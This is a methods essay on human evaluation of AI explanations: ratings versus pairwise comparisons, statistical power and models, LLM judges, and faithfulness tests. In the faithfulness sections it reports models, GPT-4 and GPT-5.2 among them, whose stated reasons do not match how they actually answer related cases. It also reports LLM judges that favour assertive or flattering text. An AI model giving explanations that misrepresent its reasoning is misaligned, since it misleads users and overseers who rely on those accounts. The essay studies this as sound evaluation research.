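Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many judgments. The table's figures also hold only if no rater supplies a large share of the judgments. If s is 0.01, splitting 700 judgments among eight people would nearly double the variance, while splitting them among 70 people, ten each, would add only 9%.

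For a fixed number of judgments, one rater on each of many items gives a more precise comparison between systems than three raters on each of fewer items. Steen and Markert confirmed this for summaries. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical sycophancy, shows that when two raters' judgments have a correlation of 0.5, adding the second rater doubles the work but reduces the variance by only a quarter.

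Some claims still need several raters per item. With only one vote per item, a researcher can't measure agreement or report how many explanations all three raters accepted. Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item, partly because some of their measures compare the whole spread of people's answers. A study that mainly compares systems can collect one vote on most items and several on a random subset.

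Typical rating studies are too small to detect modest improvements. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated studies with realistic differences between raters and between items. When ratings varied as much as they did in most of its datasets, the common design of three raters and 100 items had adequate power only if two systems' average ratings differed by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a five-point scale, that is 0.8 points, more than the gap between the crowdworkers' coherence ratings for GPT-2's stories and human stories. A small study that finds a significant difference will also tend to exaggerate it, because only unusually large differences reach significance.

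### Combining comparisons of several systems

With more than two systems, researchers often estimate one strength for each from all the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model, as Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, state it, is

P(A beats B) = γA ÷ (γA + γB)

where γA and γB are the strengths of A and B. Only their ratio matters, so a system with twice another's strength should win two-thirds of the time.

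The model can predict the results of comparisons that raters never made. With ties excluded, GPT-3 beat CoS-E by about 11 to 1 and ECQA by 1.03 to 1. If GPT-3's strength is 1, ECQA's is 0.97 and CoS-E's is 0.09, so ECQA should beat CoS-E in 0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 0.09), or about 91%, of comparisons. This assumes that raters judged every pair on the same scale of quality. If they judged CoS-E mainly on its grammar and ECQA on its length, the prediction could be wrong. The model also cannot represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

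The basic formula also does not handle ties. Ocampo and colleagues replace each tie with two comparisons, one won by each side. This is simple, but it gives a tie twice the weight of a win. The 750 judgments in the e-SNLI data would become 823 comparisons, and an interval that treated all 823 as separate judgments would be too narrow. Counting each tie as half a win for each side keeps the total at 750.

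An extension by the statistician Roger Davidson estimates the probability of a tie directly. It adds a term to the denominator:

D = γA + γB + ν√(γA × γB)

P(A wins) = γA ÷ D

P(tie) = ν√(γA × γB) ÷ D

The parameter ν measures how readily raters call a tie, and ν = 0 gives the original model. For GPT-3 and e-SNLI, strengths in the ratio 305 to 372 and a ν of 0.22 reproduce the observed shares exactly. With the same ν, equally strong systems would tie 9.8% of the time, and systems whose strengths differed tenfold would tie 5.9% of the time. It is plausible, but not guaranteed, that ties become rarer as the difference in strength grows. In the Chatbot Arena votes, ties depended much more on how easy the question was than on how close the models were.

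*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) fitted Davidson's model to experts' comparisons of 150 Chinese paintings and also used Elo, a method from chess that updates each competitor's score after every result. The two methods ranked the paintings almost identically (Spearman correlation 0.995). However, both used the same expert ratings as fixed points, and without these the average gap between the two methods' scores grew from 0.16 to 0.28 on a five-point scale. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for either model than it first appears.

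### A model for ratings

An ordinal model, which doesn't assume equal steps between ratings, can also allow for strict raters and difficult items. Steen and Markert used one for their seven-point ratings. In simplified form, it is

log-odds of a rating of c or lower = θc − (system + rater + item)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that something happens to the probability that it doesn't. Each θc is a boundary between two neighboring ratings. The other terms describe how good the system is, how generous the rater is and how well explanations of that item tend to score.

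For example, take a scale of poor, adequate and good, with boundaries at −1 and 1.

| | Poor | Adequate | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system, average rater | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| Better system (+0.5), average rater | 18% | 44% | 38% |
| Ordinary system, strict rater (−1) | 50% | 38% | 12% |

The model can distinguish a strict rater from a bad system only if raters overlap in the systems they judge. Ideally, every rater judges every system. Steen and Markert's full model also includes terms for differences in which system each rater prefers and in how well each system does on different documents. Without those terms, the analysis would count one rater's preference for a system as many separate pieces of evidence.

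Ordinal models don't always change the conclusion. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) applied them to experts' ratings of simulated counseling. One of three AI counselors scored below the other two on all five outcomes, which was consistent with the analysis of ordinary scores. The check is still worthwhile because it shows readers that the result doesn't depend on assuming equal steps between rating points.

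### Showing that two systems are about equal

If the e-SNLI raters had always agreed on each item, the interval would run from −20.7 to +2.8. The difference would not be significant, because the interval includes zero, but the data would also be compatible with a human lead of 20 points. A non-significant result is therefore not enough to show parity, since asking ten people about ten explanations could produce one simply because the sample is so small.

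An equivalence test, like the one Saha and colleagues ran for grammar, assumes that there is a meaningful difference unless the data show otherwise. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would still count as practically equal. The researcher can claim equivalence at the 5% level only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at 5% each, one for whether the system is worse by more than the margin and one for whether it is better by more than the margin.

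In the draw between GPT-3 and ECQA, for example, GPT-3 had 343 wins, 73 ties and 334 losses, a net preference of +1.2 points. With three raters per item and an r of about 0.4, in line with an alpha of 0.43, the 90% interval runs from −6.5 to +8.9. That supports equivalence within 10 points but not within 5. This is only an illustration, because the researchers set no margin, and it ignores differences between the 17 raters. If s were 0.02, the interval would reach +10.5 and would no longer support equivalence within 10 points.

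The margin should depend on how large a difference matters to readers, not on the sample size. With a 10-point margin, a system that wins 40% of comparisons and loses 50% would pass, which may be fine for trivia but not for medical advice. For a claim that a system explains at least as well as a human, only the lower end of the interval matters, because the claim still holds if the system is better.

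Showing that two systems are equivalent takes many judgments. Even if the systems are truly equal and tie 10% of the time, a study needs about 770 independent judgments for an 80% chance of confirming that their win rates differ by less than 10 percentage points, and about 3,100 for a margin of 5 points.

### Correcting for several criteria

Even researchers who name one main outcome in advance usually want to test their other criteria as well, and each extra test adds to the risk of a false finding. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so that each of five criteria needs a p-value of 0.01 or less. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real one.)

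Holm's method gives the same protection against any false finding but misses fewer real differences. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and aims to keep the expected share of false findings among all reported differences at 5%. Its thresholds rise from 0.01 to 0.05 in equal steps, and every criterion up to the last one that meets its threshold counts as showing a difference.

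| p-value | Holm's threshold | Difference? | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.011 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | No | 0.03 | Yes |
| 0.030 | 0.025 | No | 0.04 | Yes |
| 0.200 | 0.050 | No | 0.05 | No |

Without correction, four of these made-up results would be significant. One would remain significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and all four under Benjamini-Hochberg. Holm suits a study where people will act on each conclusion separately, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits an early search for strengths and weaknesses that will be tested again.

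The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every test the researcher ran. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies it to all pairs of models, not just those a user might want to report. In the fact-checking study, five criteria, two datasets and three pairs of explanations would make 30 tests. If no real differences existed, testing each at the 5% level would produce 1.5 significant results on average.

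## When the two designs give different answers

If people judge the same texts under both designs, a researcher can convert the ratings to preferences and check them against the direct comparisons. If explanation A scores 5 and explanation B scores 4, A is preferred, and equal scores count as a tie. Each pair then has one result from the ratings and one from the direct comparison, and the two should match. This is a stricter test than comparing GPT-3's acceptance rate with its win rate against CoS-E, because those two rates measure different things.

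### How often the verdicts match

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had crowdworkers judge 500 pairs of responses that Alpaca-7B, a small language model, wrote to various instructions. Thirteen workers scored responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw both responses in a pair together and chose one or called them equal. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgments of three of them. Each cell below gives a percentage of all pairs.

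| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first response | Comparison: second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings: first response | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings: second response | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The two designs gave the same verdict for 40.6% of pairs (13.3 + 13.1 + 14.2). The paper's headline figure is the remaining disagreement, about 60%, but most of that comes from pairs where one design produced a winner and the other a tie (45% of all pairs). The designs picked opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs, about a third of the pairs where both picked a winner.

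That is still poor agreement. With these shares of wins and ties, unrelated verdicts would match about 33% of the time, so the observed 40.6% gives a kappa of only 0.11. When both designs produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Some of the ties come from details of the forms. About 80% of the responses scored above 4, and many received a perfect 7, so two responses could easily tie. If the researchers rounded each average rating to a whole number, as they did when they measured agreement between raters, averages of 4.67 and 5.33 would also have become a tie. The comparison form, by contrast, included an instruction to use the "equal" option sparingly. A finer scale and a neutral instruction would probably have removed some of the mismatches.

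### How much of the disagreement is noise

The two groups of workers in this experiment were separate, and they would have disagreed to some extent even if they had used the same design. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment as evidence that ratings and rankings conflict even when they come from the same people.

In the paper, Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's pairwise choices with the majority choice of three others and found 62.7% agreement. They counted a match as 1 and a tie paired with a win as half. The same scoring applied to the table gives 40.6 + 45.0/2, or 63.1%. The ratings therefore agreed with the pairwise choices about as well as one worker agreed with the majority of three others. Chance alone would give about 56% for the table.

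The design may still have an effect. For each design, the verdicts in the table come from a panel of three people, and a panel's verdict is steadier than one person's. Two panels using the same design should therefore have agreed more than 62.7% of the time, but the study had no second panel to show how much more. The researchers repeated their analysis with different sets of three workers and found that the mismatch rate hardly changed. They considered this a sign of robustness, but noise also produces a stable mismatch rate, just as two series of coin tosses differ about half the time however often they are repeated.

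When the two designs picked different winners, the responses were closer in quality. Their ratings differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 points when the designs agreed, and votes in the comparison task were more evenly split. Noise would produce this pattern, but so would a real effect of the design that matters only when two responses are close in quality.

A study with many more judgments per item gives a better idea of how much of the disagreement is noise. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) measured how positive or negative 3,207 words and phrases sounded. It compared ordinary ratings with best-worst scaling, in which people see a few terms at once and pick the most and least positive. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85 with three judgments per term and 0.93 with twenty, so part of the disagreement was noise that more data removed.

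The remaining disagreement was concentrated in complicated phrases. The correlation was 0.74 for phrases containing a negation, but close to zero for the 83 of those phrases that were positive overall. The near-zero correlation exaggerates the disagreement, because phrases that are all mildly positive have only small differences for either method to detect. Still, explanations are more complicated than phrases, so collecting more judgments may not make the two designs agree fully.

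### Systems trained on the same kind of feedback

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether an evaluation design favors systems trained on the same kind of feedback. GPT-3.5 rated some responses and compared others, and the researchers trained one scoring model on the ratings and another on the comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses and each scoring model selected the one it scored highest. Crowdworkers then judged the selected responses against those of DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model.

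In pairwise comparisons, with ties counted as half a win, a randomly chosen Alpaca response won 33.9% of the time. Using the ratings-trained model to choose the response raised this to 39.2%, and using the comparison-trained model raised it to 45.1%, a lead of 5.9 points. When crowdworkers rated the responses separately, the ratings-trained model led by 0.7 points, with a gain of 5.0 points compared with 4.3 for the comparison-trained model.

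A difference of 0.7 points over 553 instructions is well within sampling error, so the human judgments show that the lead disappeared under ratings, but not that it reversed. The order did reverse with GPT-3.5 as the judge and a different type of scoring model. The ratings-trained model led by 47.7% to 42.0% under ratings, and the comparison-trained model led by 47.3% to 43.9% under comparisons. GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training feedback, so each scoring model had learned to predict the judge's decisions in one of the two formats, which makes the reversal less surprising.

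Developers commonly train chatbots on people's pairwise choices. This training may help a chatbot in a pairwise study of explanations but help it less, or not at all, when people rate each explanation separately. Researchers comparing models from different developers should report how each was trained, if known, and check the pairwise result with ratings before calling one model the better explainer.

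### Whether comparisons are more reliable

When the designs disagree, researchers often trust the comparisons, because raters tend to agree more when they compare. According to Gehrmann and colleagues, Belz and Kow argued in 2010 that rating scales are unintuitive, produce low agreement and do not suit most statistical measures. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, raters agreed more when they compared, and each comparison took 25 seconds, while each rating took 31. The two designs ranked the gestures in moderately similar orders, and the study concluded that both can be used to compare systems. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found higher agreement for comparisons, though with only eight participants.

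Song and colleagues had the same translators use three designs: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in translations shown side by side, and choosing the better of two translations, with a tie option. In the first two, the number and severity of the errors determined each translation's score. To measure agreement, the researchers converted every result into a preference or a tie.

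| | Marking errors, one at a time | Marking errors, side by side | Choosing, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Alpha, English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English to German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |

The paper's abstract reports higher agreement for the side-by-side designs, but according to its limitations section, neither design increased agreement significantly. For simple choices, alpha rose by only 0.020 and 0.006. The one large rise came when translators working into German marked errors side by side. Looking for specific faults may therefore raise agreement more than seeing two texts together does. In a study of explanations, raters could mark false or irrelevant statements in both texts before choosing between them.

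Pairwise comparison also produced more ties, which is not necessarily a weakness. Translators were less consistent about shared errors when they saw one text at a time, so some of the texts that won in that design probably won by chance.

These differences had little effect on which system won. All three designs favored the same translation system in nine of the ten pairs tested. In the tenth, both error-marking designs significantly favored one system while the simple choice favored the other, but not significantly (p = 0.258). More than a third of the choices for that pair were ties.

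In Song and colleagues' study, simple choices found a difference at the 5% level in eight of the ten pairs, while each error-marking design did so in six. These results suggest that simple choices are not less able to detect subtle differences, although the paper concludes that they are. Simple choices also cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. A researcher who only needs to know which system is better can reasonably use them. The study is weaker evidence about ordinary rating scales, because the translators never gave a translation an overall score.

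### The same experts, rating and comparing

Zhao and colleagues' study of Chinese paintings comes closer to a direct test. Fifteen specialists, five for each of three types of painting, rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and use of color. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities.

The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons (average Kendall's W of 0.795) than from ratings (0.697). But each expert's ranking from comparisons used 612 judgments per quality, or about 24 for each painting, while the ranking from ratings used one score per painting. The comparisons took the experts about 108 hours in total and the ratings about 7. With 15 times as many hours for rating, the researchers could have collected far more ratings and averaged out much of the noise.

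A fairer measure converts the ratings into preferences for the same 612 pairs. By this measure, the experts still agreed more when comparing than when rating, but the gap was smaller. Alpha was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.309 for ratings, and all five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when comparing and 28.7% when rating. Some of the gap may come from practice, since the experts always gave ratings first and already knew the paintings when they made comparisons. The gap was largest for overall quality and smallest for use of color, so comparison may help most when a criterion is vague.

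People can also find a shared scale difficult to use, even after seeing reference paintings for every score. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Different types of painting may explain part of this variation.

In the pairwise comparisons, every expert chose the painting labeled A more than half the time (52.8% to 70.0%). Either the better painting was labeled A more often, or the experts favored one side. Random placement would have ruled out the first explanation.

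Zhao and colleagues combined the two designs. For each quality, they picked three to six paintings that had average ratings near 2, 3 or 4 and that the experts had largely agreed on. They kept the final scores of these paintings close to their average ratings and used the comparisons to place all the other paintings around them. The final scores combine the finer ordering from the comparisons with the meaning of the rating scale.

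The same method would suit explanations. Suppose raters agree that three explanations deserve a 2, a 3 and a 4. If a new explanation usually beats the one rated 3 and usually loses to the one rated 4, its quality is between 3 and 4, which a win rate alone would not show. This placement is only as accurate as the three original ratings, so they should come from a larger panel than the one that makes the comparisons.

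### Asking for the probability that a system is better

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky compared stories by human writers with stories by four sizes of GPT-3, called ada, babbage, curie and davinci from smallest to largest. Ninety crowdworkers each read stories by all five writers, counting the humans as one, for the same five prompts, without knowing which writer was human. They estimated the percentage chance that one writer was better than another, then rated one story by each writer from 1 to 5. The researchers assumed that larger models write better, that humans write better than ada, and that readers have no preference between humans and davinci. The brackets give the significance level of each difference after correction for multiple tests.

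| Writers compared | Expected result | Average chance that the first is better | Rating of the first minus the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada and human | Human better | 42.0% (10% level) | −0.82 (1% level) |
| babbage and ada | babbage better | 68.8% (1% level) | +0.64 (1% level) |
| curie and babbage | curie better | 63.0% (1% level) | +0.32 (not significant) |
| davinci and curie | davinci better | 57.5% (1% level) | +0.24 (not significant) |
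| human and davinci | No difference | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.39 (10% level) |

The five-to-two result in favor of the probability question depends on counting differences at the 10% level as significant. At the usual 5% level, the score is four to three. The probability question loses the first row because its preference for humans over ada is no longer significant, and the ratings gain the last row because humans and davinci no longer differ significantly. The ratings also put all four sizes of GPT-3 in the expected order, though two of the gaps were not significant.

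The expected results are also assumptions. We can reasonably assume that a larger model in the same family writes better stories. The assumption about humans and davinci is weaker. It rests on Clark and colleagues' finding that people could not identify GPT-3's texts, but people may prefer one kind of text even if they cannot identify its source. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also used a later version of davinci, and they shortened human stories that were longer than the longest machine story for the same prompt. A story without its ending may deserve a lower rating. The ratings that favored davinci could therefore have been correct.

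Another difference is that workers based their probabilities on five stories per writer but rated only the first. One story is a poor guide to a writer, so the ratings would have been noisier even if the type of question made no difference. The experiment also doesn't compare separate with side-by-side judgment, because the workers read all the stories side by side before answering either question.

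Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reply that noise cannot explain the weak results for ratings, because every test had nearly 100% power, even at the 0.1% significance level. They calculated power by assuming that the true differences equaled the observed ones. If power were that high, a repeat of the study would almost always find every difference significant, yet two were not significant in the original study. Under their assumption, a test that misses even the 10% level, after a correction for multiple tests, has a power of roughly 10% at the 0.1% level. The claim of nearly 100% power must therefore be wrong for those two comparisons, which are the ones it was meant to explain.

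The probability question is still worth trying, but it does not measure how much better a system is, and many people struggle with probabilities. In a second experiment, which used images, the researchers asked each worker for the chance that A was better than B and the chance that B was better than A. They removed workers whose two answers added up to more than 110% and those who failed other checks, which left 29 of 60. A fair test would ask people to rate every story they read and then give the probability.

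### Evidence from language models as judges

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, also compared the two designs, using language models in place of human raters to test whether style distracts them. They took two responses that followed all of a task's formatting instructions and rewrote one to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The models had to judge only the formatting, so the correct answer was a tie. The four models gave both responses the same score 85% to 93% of the time when they scored each one separately from 1 to 7, but called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time when they compared the two directly.

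In a second test, the researchers noted which of two answers a judge preferred and then rewrote the losing answer in one of the three styles. The judge changed its preference in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers and in about 9% when it scored them separately. These changes were not necessarily mistakes, because the test had no single criterion and a reader might prefer a more polite answer.

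Scores that rarely change could also be too coarse to register real differences. Tripathi and colleagues tested this with pairs in which one response broke one, two or three formatting instructions. Both designs could identify the better response. When the worse response also sounded assertive, comparisons by the two largest models became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two instructions. Their separate scores remained accurate, so comparison drew these models' attention to assertiveness, which should not have counted.

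Other studies of language model judges reach different conclusions. Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, had 12 models judge replies to hateful messages and compared the results with experts' ratings. They found no significant difference between direct comparisons and preferences derived from scores (p = 0.073 for replies to the same message and 0.188 for replies to different messages). Several models gave every reply the same score, which turned every pair into a tie and reduced agreement with the experts to zero. When scores varied, they sometimes worked better than direct comparisons. One model's scores matched the experts' preferences about coherence with a kappa of 0.35, against 0.25 for its direct comparisons. But the experts had only rated the replies, so the researchers derived their preferences from those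 ratings, which may have favored scoring.

*Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) found the opposite for people's emotional reactions to news. A scale built from five models' comparisons agreed with human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more than direct scores did. Pooling the five models explains little of this advantage, because GPT-5.4's comparisons alone came within 1.4 points of the pooled result.

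None of these studies had people judge under both designs, so their results are weak evidence about human raters. Language models are also much more sensitive than people to which answer comes first, and they may be more sensitive to style. In Bansal and colleagues' human data, preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words, and ratings did not rise with length. But those responses were short, and other studies have found that people favor longer texts.

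A researcher can test whether a confident tone distracts raters by rewriting some explanations to sound more confident without adding content. One group of raters scores the original and confident versions separately, and another compares each version with the same rival explanation. If the confident wording helps only in the comparisons, some of the wins in the main study may be due to tone.

### Seeing one explanation or two

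Psychologists have studied similar reversals outside AI. In the 1990s, Christopher Hsee compared separate evaluation, in which people see one option, with joint evaluation, in which they see both. In one experiment, people said how much they would pay for secondhand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, but people who saw both offered more for the larger one.

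Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without something to compare them with. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can see that a cover is torn. Seeing the two dictionaries together lets people judge the number of entries.

A rater can spot clumsy grammar in an explanation read alone, but may not notice that it omits a useful reason until another explanation supplies it. A well-written explanation with little content could therefore score well alone but lose a side-by-side comparison to a clumsier one with more content. That may be why crowdworkers found GPT-2's stories less relevant to the prompt when a human story was on the same page.

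Seeing both texts can also distract raters from what matters. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, the task was to write a question of 15 to 30 words with a blank, using the word "peeling" and naming each of two people once. Both responses left out the blank. The first was a question about which of two people was better at peeling oranges, and the second was a long story about the two people sharing an orange, followed by a question and its answer.

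Workers who rated each response on its own checked it against the instructions, and they gave the first an overall score of 4 and the second a 2. Of the three workers who compared the responses, two preferred the second, one of whom called the first "kind of boring in comparison". Both responses had broken the rules, so rule-breaking did little to distinguish them, and the workers comparing them judged on other grounds. This example contradicts the paper's abstract, which says that raters gave denser responses higher scores but preferred accuracy when comparing. Here, the denser response scored lower but won the comparison.

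Bansal and colleagues also combined the two designs by having the judge see both responses and score each from 1 to 7. The resulting preferences differed from those based on separate scores for 58% of 500 pairs. The scale was the same, so seeing the responses together may have changed the judgments. However, the paper does not report whether people or GPT-3.5 gave these scores, or how often two rounds of separate scoring would have differed.

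The better design depends on what is being judged and how the explanations will be used. Most people who use a chatbot see one explanation at a time, so separate ratings are closer to their experience. Someone choosing between two systems, or replacing one dataset with another, can see both and can reasonably rely on comparisons. For factual accuracy, the better design is whichever exposes more errors, because a false statement is false even if a reader who sees only one explanation would never notice it.

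### Running both designs

A study that uses both designs should be able to separate the effect of seeing two explanations from the effect of having to choose. That takes three groups of raters, assigned at random from the same pool.

| Group | What raters see | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One explanation | Score it |
| 2 | Two explanations for the same item | Score each one |
| 3 | Two explanations for the same item | Choose one or call a tie |

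All three groups should judge the same explanations on the same criterion, with the same background information. If groups 1 and 2 disagree, seeing both explanations has probably changed the judgments. If groups 2 and 3 disagree, the form of the answer is the more likely cause. With separate groups, nobody has to judge an explanation twice. If there are too few raters, the same people can use both designs with a break in between, and half should start with each.

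Each group also needs two panels, so that the researcher can measure how much people disagree under the same design. With 100 items, two explanations per item, and panels of three, group 1 would give 1,200 scores, and groups 2 and 3 would each make 600 pairwise judgments.

For each item, the researcher then calculates how strongly each panel favored explanation A. For scores, this is A's average minus B's, and for choices it is A's share of votes minus B's. If two designs measure the same thing and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between them should be about

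√(correlation between the two rating panels × correlation between the two comparison panels)

Suppose two rating panels' scores for the same items have a correlation of 0.50, and two comparison panels' scores have a correlation of 0.60. If both designs measure the same thing, the correlation between one rating panel and one comparison panel should be about √(0.50 × 0.60), or 0.55. An observed correlation of 0.52 would suggest that noise explains nearly all the disagreement between the designs, while 0.25 would suggest that they measure partly different things. Because all these correlations are uncertain, the researcher should resample the items to calculate an interval for the gap between the observed and expected correlations.

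### Reporting a conflict

If system A wins most comparisons but system B has the higher average rating, the researcher should first convert the ratings into wins, losses and ties. If A then leads under both designs, the raters did not contradict each other, because A won more often but B won by larger margins. The researcher should then report how many of A's explanations were much worse than B's.

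If the conflict remains, it could still be due to chance. A significant lead in one design and a non-significant lead in the other do not establish a conflict, even if they point in opposite directions, because the second could easily be noise. If both results are expressed as net preferences, the researcher can calculate a confidence interval for the difference between them. If that interval includes zero, the study has not shown that the design matters.

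When the difference is clear, the researcher should read the items on which the verdicts reversed, along with raters' reasons if the study collected them. The reversals may come from one kind of item, such as those where A's explanation is longer or where both explanations make the same mistake. Reading these items can suggest a cause, but the researcher has to confirm it on a new sample, since almost any set of items will have something in common.

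The main result should come from the design the researcher chose beforehand to fit the claim. The other design's result should appear next to it, in both the abstract and the body. Averaging the two would hide the conflict. A clear report might read (with made-up numbers): "Raters who saw both explanations preferred system A by a net 12 points (95% interval 5 to 19). Raters who scored them separately preferred system B by a net 9 points (2 to 16). Most reversals occurred on items where A's explanation was longer."

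## Faithfulness, undetected errors and usefulness, which neither design measures

Ratings and comparisons both record only what people think after reading an explanation. Even when their results agree, they can't show whether the explanation describes how the model reached its answer, contains a false statement that nobody noticed, or helps anyone. Evaluators need a separate test for each of these questions.

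### Raters cannot see faithfulness

Raters see only the text, not the process behind the answer, so their ratings can stay the same when faithfulness changes. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes a method for training models so that what influences their explanations better matches what influences their answers. Three people rated the plausibility of 80 explanations, and the average was 2.92 out of 3 for those from before the training and 2.88 for those from after it. The researchers used these ratings only to check that the training had not made the explanations worse, and they acknowledge that people cannot judge the match itself.

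Comparing a model's explanation with a gold reference doesn't measure faithfulness, because a human explanation of why "being employed" is the right answer contains no information about why the model chose it.

### Predicting the model's other answers

A simulatability test checks an explanation against the model's behavior. If the explanation is faithful, a person who reads it should be able to predict how the model will answer related questions.

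In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that people in Morocco rarely eat pork for religious reasons. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when the researchers asked, GPT-4 said it was not. Raters would probably have approved of the explanation, which was sensible and factually correct, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would behave.

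To run this test on many explanations, the researchers had language models write new questions related to each one. People then decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied. Precision is the share of implied answers that the model gave. If an explanation implies an answer to seven of ten questions, and the model gives the implied answer to five of those seven, precision is 5/7, or 71%.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. When the researchers forced a model to explain the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Ratings may miss this mismatch, since Wiegreffe and colleagues had reported that GPT-3 could explain an answer equally well whether or not it matched its own prediction.

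Precision was almost unrelated to plausibility. Across four explanations of the same question, the average Spearman correlation between the two was 0.021. The researchers argue that noise can't explain the low figure, because different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.376. But their argument doesn't account for noise in the precision scores, each of which came from only a few new questions. The true correlation may therefore be somewhat higher, though probably not high enough for plausibility to serve as a measure of precision.

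### Whether explanations improve the predictions

High precision doesn't prove that the explanation was informative, because people might have predicted the model's answers just as well without it. The test therefore needs a baseline in which people see the original question and the model's answer but no explanation.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this version with 28 people and GPT-4's explanations.

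| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Participants became much more confident but hardly more accurate. The gain of two percentage points is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could well be due to chance. According to the abstract, explanations consistently improved accuracy for both people and language models, but on questions written by language models, people's accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points.

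Participants' notes suggest that explanations helped most when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a convincing but irrelevant detail. One participant reasoned that, since the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, the model would call police work dangerous.

The results are better when language models make the predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the questions described a person, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and asked for a yes/no verdict. Five other models predicted each model's verdict on a similar case, with and without its explanation of the first. The researchers measured the share of prediction errors that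 the explanations removed:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the normalized gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations were more informative than those of another model that had given the same answer, so they seem to contain some information specific to the model that wrote them.

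However, between about 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one test, a car would kill four men if it drove straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A rater who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt that the model followed its stated principle.

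These results may not apply to human readers. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised the accuracy of language model judges by about 15 to 32 points on average, compared with two points for people. The models could decline to predict, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. On the items that people also judged, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Showing that explanations help people understand a model still requires human participants.

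### What a simulatability test can miss

A wrong prediction doesn't always mean that an explanation was unfaithful. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks. If it wrongly treats pigs as non-omnivores, it can answer that pigs can't use chopsticks and still be consistent with its explanation. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, or change an answer when a comma disappears, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable*. The researcher should therefore ask the model each new question several times, in more than one wording.

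Correct predictions don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Suppose a model's diagnosis depends on cholesterol, but its explanation mentions the patient's age instead. If older patients in the sample usually have higher cholesterol, readers who rely on age will still predict most of the model's answers. To find out which factor the model uses, the researcher needs new cases in which age changes and cholesterol stays the same, or the reverse.

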